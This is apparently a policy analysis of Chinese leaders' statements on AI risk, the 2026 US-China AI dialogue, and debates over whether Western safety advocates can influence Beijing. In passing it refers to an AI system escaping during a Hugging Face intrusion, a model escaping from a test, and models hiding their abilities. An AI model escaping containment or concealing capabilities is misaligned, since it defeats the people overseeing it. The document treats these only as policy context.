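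Duff could also repeat the count with Amodei's September essay. In May he saw no coherent official position on advanced AI and thought this left room for Western ideas. But in September a foreign ministry spokesman responded to the American debate by criticising "fearmongering", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty*. In late November the *Global Times* article *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI* contrasted an American "freak-out" with China's "clear-eyed" discussion. A second count would show whether technology websites had taken up this criticism or were still summarising Amodei without taking sides.

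## Xi Jinping's statements on AI risk and the talks with the United States

On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that measures to prevent loss of control over AI needed constant improvement. Ten weeks later he and Donald Trump agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Some outside safety advocates have relied heavily on such statements, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group, has based a memo on them. But the talks have produced few results so far, and specialists disagree about what Xi meant.

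### What leaders said before July 2026

In a speech about AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against unchecked global competition. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) led with his warning. In February 2025, a Politburo session placed AI under public security, as the Third Plenum had done in 2024. Neither meeting made clear which dangers the leaders had in mind.

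Premier Li Qiang was more concerned about access to AI. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, he proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. According to Geopolitechs (2025), he suggested that other countries make AI available to everyone, innovate together and govern it jointly. *China calls for global AI cooperation* reports that he also warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and complained about the supply of chips and limits on the exchange of talent. He did not name the United States, but he was obviously criticising its export controls.

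Xi took up AI risk in stages. In DigiChina's *Forum*, where several specialists discuss the Shanghai speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the research institute MERICS says that he warned a Politburo study session in January 2026 about loss of control over future technologies in general. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group adds that Xi gave AI safety more attention than usual at a national science conference a few days before he went to Shanghai.

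### The speech in Shanghai

Risk was the second of Xi's four themes, after openness and before cultural diversity and global governance. In the official English version (Xi 2026, *Full text*), he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". In the same paragraph he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a familiar Chinese complaint about American restrictions. He returned to loss of control near the end. Arcesati knows of no earlier time Xi applied the term specifically to AI.

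The official translation is accurate on loss of control, but elsewhere it makes Xi sound more cautious than he did in Chinese. The table uses the bilingual text of *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (Xi, 2026).

| Official English | Closer to the Chinese |
|---|---|
| China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development" | China gives equal weight to development and *anquan* |
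| Oversight should be "precise and effective" | Officials should judge precisely how far regulation goes |
| AI should be "safe, secure and controllable" | AI should be *anquan*, reliable and controllable |

In the first two rows, the Chinese text leaves more room for growth. The third row repeats the formula Xi used in 2018.

Most of the wording on risk also has earlier Chinese sources, in Xi's 2023 initiative and TC260's frameworks. His distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks resembles the 2025 framework's classification. In the speech, Xi therefore gave his authority to ideas already circulating among Chinese experts, and foreign influence isn't needed to explain any of the text. The speech wasn't a response to the intrusion into Hugging Face either, because OpenAI's part in that became public only afterwards.

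### A world AI organisation without the West

The day before Xi spoke, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Foreign minister Wang Yi signed for China. Asia Society lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Serbia and Cuba among the reported founders, and no major Western democracy joined. WAICO is an independent intergovernmental body. It invokes the principles of the UN Charter but is not part of the United Nations.

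Ten days earlier, the UN had held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva and invited all its members. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the Shanghai conference for Asia Society, describes two views of WAICO's overlap with the UN. One is that China wants WAICO to set standards and make countries dependent on Chinese technology before the UN agrees on anything binding. The other is that WAICO would provide training and computing power that poorer countries need and that the UN also wants to fund. Graylin thinks the first view is right about China's intentions and the second is right about what WAICO will do.

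China has reason to think its offer will appeal to governments. In more than 1,500 submissions to the UN dialogue, most non-governmental groups ranked safety first, while governments ranked building their own capacity first. Xi's promises in Shanghai addressed the governments' priority. Over five years, China is to offer developing countries 5,000 training places, open AI cooperation centres with regional bodies such as the African Union, and help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system.

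WAICO's role in safety is much less clear. A month after the launch, Thome (2026) wrote in the *China Brief* article *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* that little was known about the organisation. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China notes in the DigiChina forum that China's earlier attempts to found technology governance bodies were not particularly successful, though she finds this offer more attractive than most.

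### Three summits, two accounts of each

China and the United States had held official talks on AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the talks ended without a joint statement or project. The Americans raised misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to export controls on chips. That November, President Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two governments then held no formal discussion of AI risks until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026.

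| Meeting | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 13–15 May | The presidents agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI | No formal announcement; officials spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors |
| Washington, late September | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November, and a channel for AI incidents | A "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange by November, and a channel for SI incidents |
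| Shenzhen, 19 November | The two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control | Humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes |

The accounts of the Beijing summit differ most. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed the dialogue on 19 May and said its purpose was to promote the development and governance of AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a narrower aim, a protocol on best practices so that "non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had talked about guardrails, but that it was hard to agree on them while the two countries were competing. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* concludes that AI got only "a light touch" at the summit.

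Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). Beijing did not confirm that timetable, and in late July Lu said the dialogue was still taking shape.

Less than two weeks before the next summit, state security minister Chen Yixin published his article on the danger that Anthropic's and OpenAI's cyber models posed to Chinese infrastructure. Chen treated American AI as a threat to defend against, while Xi was preparing to discuss shared risks in Washington. The two positions are compatible, because a government that fears another country's models has reason to want better defences and advance warning.

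In September the two governments published nearly the same text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which say that the dialogue will "exchange views on risks and benefits". They differ mainly in what they call the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese version says AI throughout. Neither version mentions limits on what either country may build. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

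In a speech on 10 November, Bessent was more ambitious. He expected the two governments to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest either government's proposals for the talks have come to what outside safety advocates want, because it concerns the models as well as the people who might misuse them.

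After the Shenzhen meeting, each government again stressed a different point. Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported Xi's general remarks about security risks and human control. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The agreement's scope is also uncertain. In the interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent referred first to "any military decisions" and then to a "major military operation", a narrower phrase that would exclude most uses of AI in war. If China confirmed it, even the narrower version would go beyond the Lima statement on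 nuclear weapons.

According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), Trump said he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and that both wanted "moderate regulations". He did not say what the guardrails were. He also said he would oppose regulation that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

### What has met and what binds

The September texts promised a "next exchange" in or by November. The word "next" suggests that the governments counted an earlier contact as an exchange, perhaps the talks before the summit, in which Bessent focused on the incident channel. The presidents then discussed AI in Shenzhen, which may count as the promised exchange. But neither government appears to have announced a formal session of the dialogue, named its delegation or published an agenda. By contrast, China's commerce ministry announced the inaugural meeting of the Board of Trade, another product of the summits,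 which took place by video on 13 November.

The incident channel is no further along. The White House said in September that the two countries had agreed to establish it. By November, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described an agreement in principle to explore a mechanism, whose scope and operation remained unclear. The governments have not said which incidents the channel would cover or how much they would tell each other. A channel that covered only attacks by hackers would be useful, but it would not require either country to report that one of its own models had escaped from a test.

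None of the published statements requires either government to report an incident, share a test result or delay a model. The Lima statement and the one Bessent described are political commitments with no way to verify compliance. Xi's speech may have more influence within China than these agreements have between the two countries.

As of early December, the leaders were due to meet again in the middle of the month at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters expected them to settle tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce there, and did not mention AI as a likely topic.

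Even with political support, the dialogue will be hard to staff. Asia Society describes a gap between expertise and authority in both governments. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced models, but it relies on voluntary agreements with companies and cannot stop a release. In June 2026 officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations. China has no agency with clear authority to evaluate the most capable models. Diplomats and White House staff led the Geneva talks, and Asia Society says this is why the talks did not survive the change of American president. Sun Chenghao, who studies security at Tsinghua University, told The Straits Times that the summits should be judged by whether they led to working arrangements that didn't need a president to step in each time.

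### How specialists read Xi's speech

Some specialists took the speech as evidence that China's leaders had begun to worry about losing control of AI. Paul Triolo, writing for Asia Society, called Xi's reference to safety groundbreaking. He quotes a leading safety researcher at the conference who joked that Xi's comments "could have been written by me". Arcesati, more cautiously, thinks "loss of control" probably refers to AI systems misbehaving, and that the mention of inherent risks may show concern about flaws in the models' design. But she doubts the leaders share foreign researchers' worries about AI whose goals differ from people's. She reads an essay in the party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, as defining human control more broadly, as preserving people's judgement and power.

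Graylin heard little at the same conference to support Triolo's view. Because regulators still prioritize content, he expects proposals about loss of control to fail. But his contacts were describing existing practice, which a speech could not have changed within days.

A binding test for loss of control, especially one required before a model's release, would be the best evidence for this reading. Schaefer expects the speech to lead to more capability testing before release and stricter rules on what companies can publish. The CAC official's warning in September and TC260's third framework fit that forecast, but neither created a binding requirement, and the Hugging Face intrusion could have prompted both without the speech. The mandatory standard on agent safety will provide better evidence.

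A second group of specialists stresses China's bid to lead developing countries. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina points out that Xi's lines about respecting the uniqueness of every culture were not aimed at Washington. The CAC's initiative on AI agents, released at the conference, has a section on respecting different models of governance, and the NDRC released a plan for cooperation with poorer countries. Xi also endorsed cheap open models in the speech, and Schaefer thinks China could use them to make other countries dependent on its technology.

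This reading has the most evidence, because the speech made specific promises only to developing countries and WAICO already exists. Schaefer would want to see a broader range of countries join before concluding that the effort was working. China's ambition to lead would also be clearer if WAICO began writing technical standards that its members adopted. If it only ran training courses, it would look more like an aid programme.

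Lu connects this ambition with safety. She argues that officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem when Chinese models were behind. Now that the models are close to the frontier, she argues, China needs to show foreign audiences that it understands their concerns. Her example is the Global Call for AI Red Lines of 2025, in which more than 200 people, including prominent AI researchers and former heads of state, asked for binding limits on AI development. By her account, outside safety advocates matter because they are part of an audience China wants to reassure, even if they have not changed any leader's mind about the risk.

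The speech may also have been preparation for bargaining with Washington. Lu calls it a possible opening for the bilateral dialogue, and the September agreement followed soon afterwards. Others expect Beijing to use safety talks for different ends. Before a Trump–Xi summit, McGuire argued in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China would not negotiate on AI safety in good faith unless pressured through export controls. Graylin's Chinese contacts most often wanted the United States to remove Chinese companies from its sanctions and export-control lists.

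If Beijing offered to share test results or report incidents in return for concessions on chips, that would suggest it is using safety to bargain, whereas sharing them without asking for anything would be better explained by genuine concern. So far it has done neither in public. The United States tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China threatened countermeasures the next day, yet the Chinese account of the meeting did not mention chips. Beijing may be keeping the safety talks separate from the chip dispute, or it may simply have wanted a friendly summit, which is the explanation Zhu Feng of Nanjing University favours.

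### What laboratories and unofficial talks contributed

An American laboratory clearly helped restart the talks, mainly through what its model could do. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* credits Anthropic's Mythos with putting AI safety back on the bilateral agenda in May. The Carnegie Endowment made a similar case before the summit, noting that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found software flaws experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would probably soon do the same. Bessent also brought up Mythos just before telling CNBC about the planned protocol.

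On 14 May, during the summit, Anthropic published a paper on American leadership in AI. Fudan University summarises it as a warning that Chinese laboratories could use loopholes in the chip controls to close most of the gap with American models. Anthropic was not calling for a deal with China that week. Its chief executive called for slower development in September, after Beijing had announced the dialogue.

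Foreign safety research reached at least one Chinese policy institute directly. On 13 May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, published an essay on relations with the United States. It cited the *International AI Safety Report* and gave Mythos as an example of a risk that had become global. It also warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and argued that only China and the United States could lead an effective response. The essay shows that foreign evidence was part of the Chinese debate before the summit, but not that Xi or his negotiators used it.

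The evidence on Track 2 dialogues is similar. Two scholars at Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua, which has long held talks with American experts, published proposals just before Trump arrived in Beijing. Xiao Qian warned that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, and suggested ways for the two governments to communicate about incidents. Sun Chenghao proposed building on the Lima statement by adding other nuclear powers and more detailed rules. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also proposed incident reporting and crisis communication.

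The September agreement contains a channel much like the one Xiao and Cai suggested. But hotlines between rivals date back to the Cold War, and officials in either government could have thought of one themselves. Neither government has said where its proposal came from. The scholars' suggestion to exchange methods for testing models would be easier to trace, because it is more technical and Bessent has said he expects something like it. If the dialogue produces a shared test or a common list of incidents, researchers could compare it with documents from earlier unofficial meetings.

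## The argument over whether outside safety advocates can influence Beijing

In April 2023, soon after the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause, the CAC published strict draft rules for generative AI. The draft gave some outside safety advocates hope for a deal with Beijing, three years before Trump and Xi agreed to talk about AI. People argued about the draft mostly on internet forums and offered little evidence. But they made claims about China that can be checked against later events, and people still repeat most of them.

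### Hopes for the April 2023 draft

On the day the draft came out, Meyer (2023) wrote in *Fortune* that it was a chance to reconsider the proposed pause, though he thought the rules were much what anyone would expect from Beijing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reportedly thought China's awareness of AI safety was a decade behind America's. He hoped Beijing would support a pause. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, concluded that the signs pointed to "an eager partner in a negotiation".

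Both views appear in Lao Mein (2023), *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a pseudonymous Chinese writer who thought they were badly wrong. Other foreign readers had expected less from the draft. One commenter who followed AI governance had mostly seen people suggest that it might make Americans feel less need to hurry. In May, the Carnegie Endowment (2023) similarly took the draft as a sign that China did not share the common American belief that constraining AI would be a strategic blunder.

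In the post and the comments below it, Lao Mein made five claims:

- The draft responded to a threat to stability.
- It said nothing about a treaty, just as a country that regulates nuclear power need not want fewer nuclear weapons.
- China wants to win in AI and would not settle for parity.
- Chinese members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, had spent over five years building a field of AI safety, and no field existed.
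- Importing effective altruism, or the "rationality" movement centred on LessWrong, would put Chinese people off AI safety.

A commenter objected that the post cited almost no evidence, such as Chinese newspaper reports. The objection was fair, though most of the replies also relied on personal experience.

### Stability without a treaty

The first claim has held up well. The Carnegie Endowment found that information control was a central goal of China's three founding AI rules, and neither the draft nor the final rule on generative AI mentioned loss of control. But Lao Mein also dismissed the draft as a public relations exercise that nobody in China was discussing. Chinese companies and lawyers took it seriously enough to lobby against it, and a revised version became binding that August.

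One reply was to ask why a country determined to win would make it harder to train large models. *A Red Flag*, a note in a Harvard law journal, interprets the rules as a deliberate slowdown, chosen mainly for internal political reasons. This interpretation fits the CAC's April draft better than the softer final version, which other parts of the government helped to shape.

On the treaty, Lao Mein was right about the text. The best reply accepted this but argued that it didn't matter. If Beijing saw AI as a threat to stability, it would see American models as just as threatening as Chinese ones. The party might gladly stop training large models if the United States did the same, even if it never worried about human extinction.

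Lao Mein answered that stopping while behind would amount to losing. The follow-up post, *AI Safety in China: Part 2*, went further, arguing that a deal would require Chinese superiority in AI and perhaps American help in forcing Taiwan to unify with the mainland. It added that a deal might fail if Chinese experts thought the danger was imaginary, because Beijing could then collect concessions from a frightened Washington and continue its research in secret. But the same post also said Beijing might agree to a treaty within six months, confiscate private computer chips for a national AI effort, or do both, a forecast that almost no event could prove wrong.

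The disagreement over a treaty can't be settled yet, because no American government has offered to stop training large models in return for China doing so. The talks since May 2026 support only a narrower version of the stability argument, that the two governments can discuss dangers each fears for its own reasons, such as criminals obtaining powerful models. In ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a June 2026 exchange among specialists, one contributor suggested biological weapons as another such danger and saw a small chance of an agreement to screen orders for synthetic DNA. The contributor also acknowledged that critics expect Beijing to use the talks as cover for complaints about export controls.

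*Local Detours on a Narrow Path* examined a more ambitious plan, a treaty proposed by the advocacy group ControlAI, and concluded that it would probably struggle in China because it rested on unrealistic assumptions about how one-party states work.

### The field that did appear

The fourth claim is out of date. In May 2023, *AI Safety in China: Part 2* estimated that 10 to 20 people had jobs in AI safety in China, most of them foreigners or Chinese people with foreign ties, and that fewer than 10 did technical work. The original post had predicted that there would still be no field in five years if nothing changed. Three years later, Chinese researchers were publishing dozens of technical papers a month on frontier safety. Lao Mein had also described Concordia AI as working only on field-building, but by late 2025 Concordia was testing whether DeepSeek's models refused dangerous requests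 about biology, according to *Chinese AI*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Brian Tse.

The claim was too strong even in 2023. The Carnegie Endowment traces concern among a small group of Chinese scientists to the late 2010s, and Gao Wen, Huang Tiejun and colleagues had published their article two years before the post. Lao Mein had looked mainly at forums for effective altruists and rationalists, while the researchers who mattered most were in universities and state laboratories. Lao Mein conceded in the comments that the forums were mostly for expatriates and that native Chinese discussions needed a closer look.

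One respondent cited, as small evidence of wider public interest, an interview she had given to the Chinese magazine *Sanlian Life Week* about AI safety. The article had drawn more than 100,000 views on WeChat and only positive comments. She also thought it unfair to accuse Chinese field-builders of relying on hope to create a field, since effective altruism had been much less mainstream even in the United States five years earlier.

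Lao Mein's advice has held up better than the forecast. The follow-up post recommended paying researchers well for technical work, because a field gains status in China when talented people can make careers in it. Lao Mein guessed that hiring ten graduates in Shanghai to do such work would build the field faster than hiring ten expatriates in Beijing to promote it. At the time, the founder of one small group working on the mathematics of alignment (making an AI system's goals match people's) was funding it himself, and he confirmed in the discussion that a lack of money had slowed the work. The field has since grown mostly through paid researchers at established institutions, which fits the advice, but foreign donors following that advice don't seem to have caused the growth.

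### Whether effective altruism was harmful baggage

Lao Mein thought Chinese people would accept AI safety more readily without the movements that had promoted it in the West. Colleagues who heard about AI risk found it interesting and said they might work on it if the pay was good. Altruism put them off, since many people in China regarded volunteering and charity as naive. The follow-up post called effective altruism a "toxic brand".

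Several commenters thought this far too sweeping. The woman *Sanlian Life Week* had interviewed knew many young Chinese people who wanted equality and a meaningful life. Another commenter mentioned Lei Feng, a soldier the party has long held up as a model of selfless service, and a well-known Chinese line about worrying before everyone else does. Lao Mein had also begged people never to translate Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter* fan fiction, which has drawn many English-speaking readers to the rationality movement. A Chinese translation already existed, and a commenter said it had good reviews.

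There is no good way to judge this claim, because nobody has compared how Chinese audiences respond to AI safety with and without effective altruism. The leading Chinese advocates are computer scientists and policy scholars who speak in those roles, which fits Lao Mein's view. But they already had their own authority, so they didn't need a foreign movement's name. Chinese law and politics also leave little room for independent groups, whatever their philosophy.

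Another commenter wanted to put the warnings into the party's own language, for example by calling an AI with the wrong goals one of the "hostile forces". Lao Mein thought this was a bad idea and dismissed party slogans as play-acting. Someone else worried that officials who learned about AI this way would picture a rival country and miss the technical problem. The state security ministry's response to the Hugging Face intrusion gives that worry some support, because the ministry treated an AI system's escape partly as evidence of American weakness.

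### How the message might reach officials

When asked how ideas usually enter the party, Lao Mein listed expert opinion, officials' conversations with engineer friends, the general mood among scientists and articles by influential writers. This list resembles the "world of ideas" in Sheehan's account of Chinese policymaking. It also leaves more room for outsiders to have influence than the original post suggested, because foreigners can talk to Chinese experts.

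A Westerner who had done business in China was more optimistic. He argued that most senior leaders were engineers, who follow technical arguments easily and can carry out plans over decades. Lao Mein endorsed the comment. Officials who discussed loss of control in 2026 did describe it in technical terms, which partly supports this view. But they did so after real systems had misbehaved, so the evidence may have persuaded them more than the arguments. If so, outsiders can probably help most by running experiments that show dangerous behaviour, since a Chinese laboratory can repeat an experiment without trusting the foreigner who first ran it.

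The difficulty Lao Mein described most vividly was trust. He imagined a Chinese scientist telling a friend in the Politburo that a few fringe American researchers wanted to limit AI and were acting in good faith, even though their government was trying to cripple China's AI industry. The problem remained in 2026, when Hu Xijin made much the same complaint about Anthropic's chief executive, who wanted both caution and chip controls.

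Another commenter expected Western debate to reach China without any special effort. After he and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy wrote about extinction risk for *Time*, a Chinese academic newspaper asked them for an article. He believed that Chinese decision-makers, or perhaps their children, read the Western press. Later evidence shows that the debate did reach some Chinese experts and, according to Duff's study of Chinese coverage, the wider public. It is still unknown whether decision-makers were reading these articles.

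Elon Musk, who had signed the letter calling for a pause, said after a trip to China in mid-2023 that he had told senior leaders a superintelligence built there could threaten the government's sovereignty. He thought they took this to heart, and he understood that China would begin to regulate AI. But the CAC had already published its draft by then, and the version it issued that July was softer. Musk's argument suited his audience, but nothing in the rule suggests that it had any effect.

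### A list of favourable quotations

Three years after the LessWrong argument, Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, made a more careful case that Beijing might cooperate. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is a three-page memo with footnotes, which address the earlier complaint about missing evidence. Seven of its twelve entries quote leaders, diplomats or declarations that China issued or signed, and the other five concern CnAISDA and Chinese academics.

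One of the earliest official Chinese warnings about losing control of AI came in July 2023. Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that the world should keep AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse" and make sure that people could press a stop button at critical moments. As far as specialists know, Xi did not publicly apply the term "loss of control" specifically to AI until three years later, so Chinese diplomats were using similar language abroad well before the top of the party adopted it.

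The memo is a good answer to anyone who believes that Beijing refuses to discuss the subject. That belief matters in American politics. Nathan Labenz of the Cognitive Revolution says in the podcast episode on his trip to China that about half of AI policy arguments in the United States end when someone objects that China will never slow down. Advocates who use the memo to answer this objection are trying to influence Washington, which they can do without influencing Beijing.

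The list is weak evidence of what Beijing would accept, however. MIRI collected only favourable statements, so a reader can't tell how typical they are. It included Xi's Shanghai speech but left out his complaint about overstretching national security. Four of the twelve entries feature Zeng Yi, whose willingness to sign statements about extinction does not commit the government to anything. MIRI also claims that China has signalled its willingness to engage since 2017, and cites that year's national AI plan. But the plan also set the goal of making China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, so Lao Mein could have cited it to show that China wants to win.

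The memo also makes CnAISDA sound more official than it is, calling it China's own AI safety institute without mentioning that it lacks staff and powers. It dates the association's founding to June 2025, four months after the launch in Paris. The memo would have been stronger if it had compared each statement with what the government did next, such as whether Chinese regulators had required any test for loss of control since the ambassador spoke of a stop button.

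### When "safety" includes censorship

Alex Colville of the China Media Project had already warned in 2025 against taking such language at face value. Besides Sheehan, he criticised Singer and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Singer had pointed to the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Colville found that ten of those companies also had input into the 2025 standard on generative AI, which emphasises political content. He concluded that the signatories probably understood "safety" in the pledge much as the standard does.

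He also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, for programmes to preserve Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek praised the government's work and named no programmes. Alibaba's model named some but added similar praise. Zhipu's model also denied that Taiwan had gone through any democratisation, although the company regularly sends people to international AI safety meetings.

Three models' answers to a few questions show that political controls affect what users see, which few people doubted. They don't show that the companies ignore other dangers, since a developer can censor a model and also test whether it helps people make weapons. Colville himself thinks scientists and officials are right to seek talks on catastrophic risks.

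More importantly, he argues that political control may be one of the dangers. Some writers on AI safety consider AI that helps authoritarian governments shape what people believe a catastrophic risk. This is a problem for advocates who want China to test models before release. The CAC already uses such tests to enforce political orthodoxy, and stricter testing would give it more power. Advocates could partly avoid this by working on narrow technical questions, such as how to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities, though some of those methods might also be useful to censors.

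### What Washington might shape

In *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks*, Uren (2026) argues that the United States government could have some influence on Chinese rules. Tom Uren writes a cybersecurity newsletter on Lawfare, an American website on law and national security. He expects that strong open-weight models will help all sorts of hackers, that some of their attacks will embarrass the Chinese Communist Party, and that the party will respond by restricting the release of such models. Since he expects those rules anyway, he thinks Washington should talk to Chinese regulators now, to encourage the rules and shape them to its advantage.

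Uren wrote this at the end of July 2026, and the export controls China proposed in October went partly in the direction he expected. But the automatic licences for new open-weight models would do little to keep those models from hackers, and the commerce ministry had begun work on the controls before he wrote.

The draft's computing threshold originated in the United States, which suggests that Washington could also shape Chinese regulation by writing rules that Chinese officials find worth copying. This would not require trust between the two governments.

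Uren wants Washington to talk to Chinese regulators while also tightening its chip controls and helping American companies stop Chinese laboratories from training models on the output of American ones. These policies are compatible, but they give Chinese officials a reason to suspect that safety advice is another attempt to hold China back. Uren does not expect the Trump administration to follow his strategy, because he doubts that it can plan for the long term.

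### How foreign money could backfire

Some people in the effective altruism movement have warned that if a large Western foundation began sending millions of dollars to Chinese university groups and think tanks for AI safety research, Beijing would see it as a foreign influence operation in a high-priority field and might turn against Western-style AI safety altogether. They prefer published experiments and informal talks between experts. They also want Americans to stop talking about a Manhattan Project for AI, because it could push China into a race.

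Lao Mein expected no such reaction in 2023, saying the government would most likely do nothing about a well-funded safety project because it did not care about the subject. That reasoning no longer holds, because Xi has since spoken about loss of control and officials have discussed treating leaks of core AI technology as a national security offence. As the government takes AI risk more seriously, it has more reason to ask who is funding the research.

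Chinese law already limits what foreign donors can do. The law on overseas non-governmental organisations, in force since January 2017, puts foreign nonprofits under police supervision. They may work in fields that include science and technology, but they must either register an office, which requires an approved Chinese body as sponsor, or find a Chinese partner to file for a temporary activity lasting up to a year. A group that has done neither may not operate in mainland China or pay anyone there to act on its behalf. The law also bans political activities without defining them closely, so a group that paid for research on testing AI models would face less legal risk than one that campaigned for a new rule.

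Exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities or scientific institutes fall under separate rules, so a foreign university can write a paper with Chinese scientists more easily than a foreign charity can found a think tank in Beijing. Most documented contact between outside advocates and Chinese experts has taken the easier route of joint papers, conferences and dialogues. No public case shows the authorities punishing anyone for taking foreign money for AI safety. The warning about a backlash is therefore untested, but a donor who ignored it would risk Chinese researchers' careers as well as the donation.

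### Whether China is racing to build AGI

The claim that China wants to win is the hardest of Lao Mein's five to assess, because people disagree about what the contest is. In American debates it is usually a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). DMMF's Effective Altruism Forum post *What are the arguments that support China building AGI* asked why so many people assumed that China would go ahead if the United States slowed down. One commenter called this assumption among the most common objections to slowing down, but far from obvious, and cited the Chinese leadership's concern about global dangers such as climate change. That is weak evidence, since a government can worry about the climate and still want the best AI.

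Those who doubt that there is a single race have better evidence in China's economic policy. A guest on Ross Douthat's podcast, in *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, says China is running several races at once, because it wants its models to keep pace with American ones but also to be small, cheap and widely used. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China argued similarly in a bulletin for the Sinica Podcast after Xi's speech in July 2026. She reads Xi as putting long-term development and social stability ahead of building the most advanced model quickly. She thinks this explains why Beijing has taken a hard line on imports of Nvidia's chips, which a government rushing to build that model would presumably welcome.

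The case that China is racing rests more on what companies and security specialists do. One contributor to the ChinaFile exchange says that Chinese laboratories all began to pursue coding ability after Anthropic called it the key to AI that improves itself. Another reports that Chinese cybersecurity companies are trying to catch up with American models that find and exploit software flaws. The founder of 360 Security Technology, one of these companies, expects agents and computing power to determine who wins cyber conflicts. A third contributor doubts that there is a single race but agrees that competition between the two countries is most real in military technology.

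Both sides also have to account for China's shortage of chips. Uren quotes two journalists who toured Chinese AI laboratories in May 2026 and heard nearly every researcher complain that their company lacked the computing power to train and run models. A country with that shortage would concentrate on small, efficient models and practical uses even if its leaders wanted AGI, so China's emphasis on wide use is weaker evidence of its leaders' aims than it first appears. The policy on Nvidia's chips is better evidence because Beijing had a choice there, though it may only show that the leadership puts self-reliance ahead of speed.

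Observers also disagree about how close China is to the frontier. In June a ChinaFile contributor thought the gap with American models was widening, and described Chinese AI as intellectually passive because it took its ideas, and sometimes its training material, from Silicon Valley. A month later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which American and British government testers judged roughly equal to the best American models of about six months earlier. If Chinese laboratories still depend this much on American work, a slowdown in the United States would probably slow them too, at least for a while. But because they are only about six months behind, they would have a realistic chance of taking the lead if the Americans stopped.

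On the public evidence, Chinese companies are competing hard to match the best American models, but the government has not made AGI its overriding goal. Lao Mein was right about the ambition to lead but wrong, or at least premature, to conclude that it ruled out any restraint. The proposed export controls show that Beijing will restrict its strongest models when it sees an advantage. A government that cares most about spreading AI through the economy also has less to lose from limits on the most extreme systems than one whose overriding goal is to build them. But it may also have less reason to think about those systems, in which case outside advocates would first have to convince it that the danger was close.
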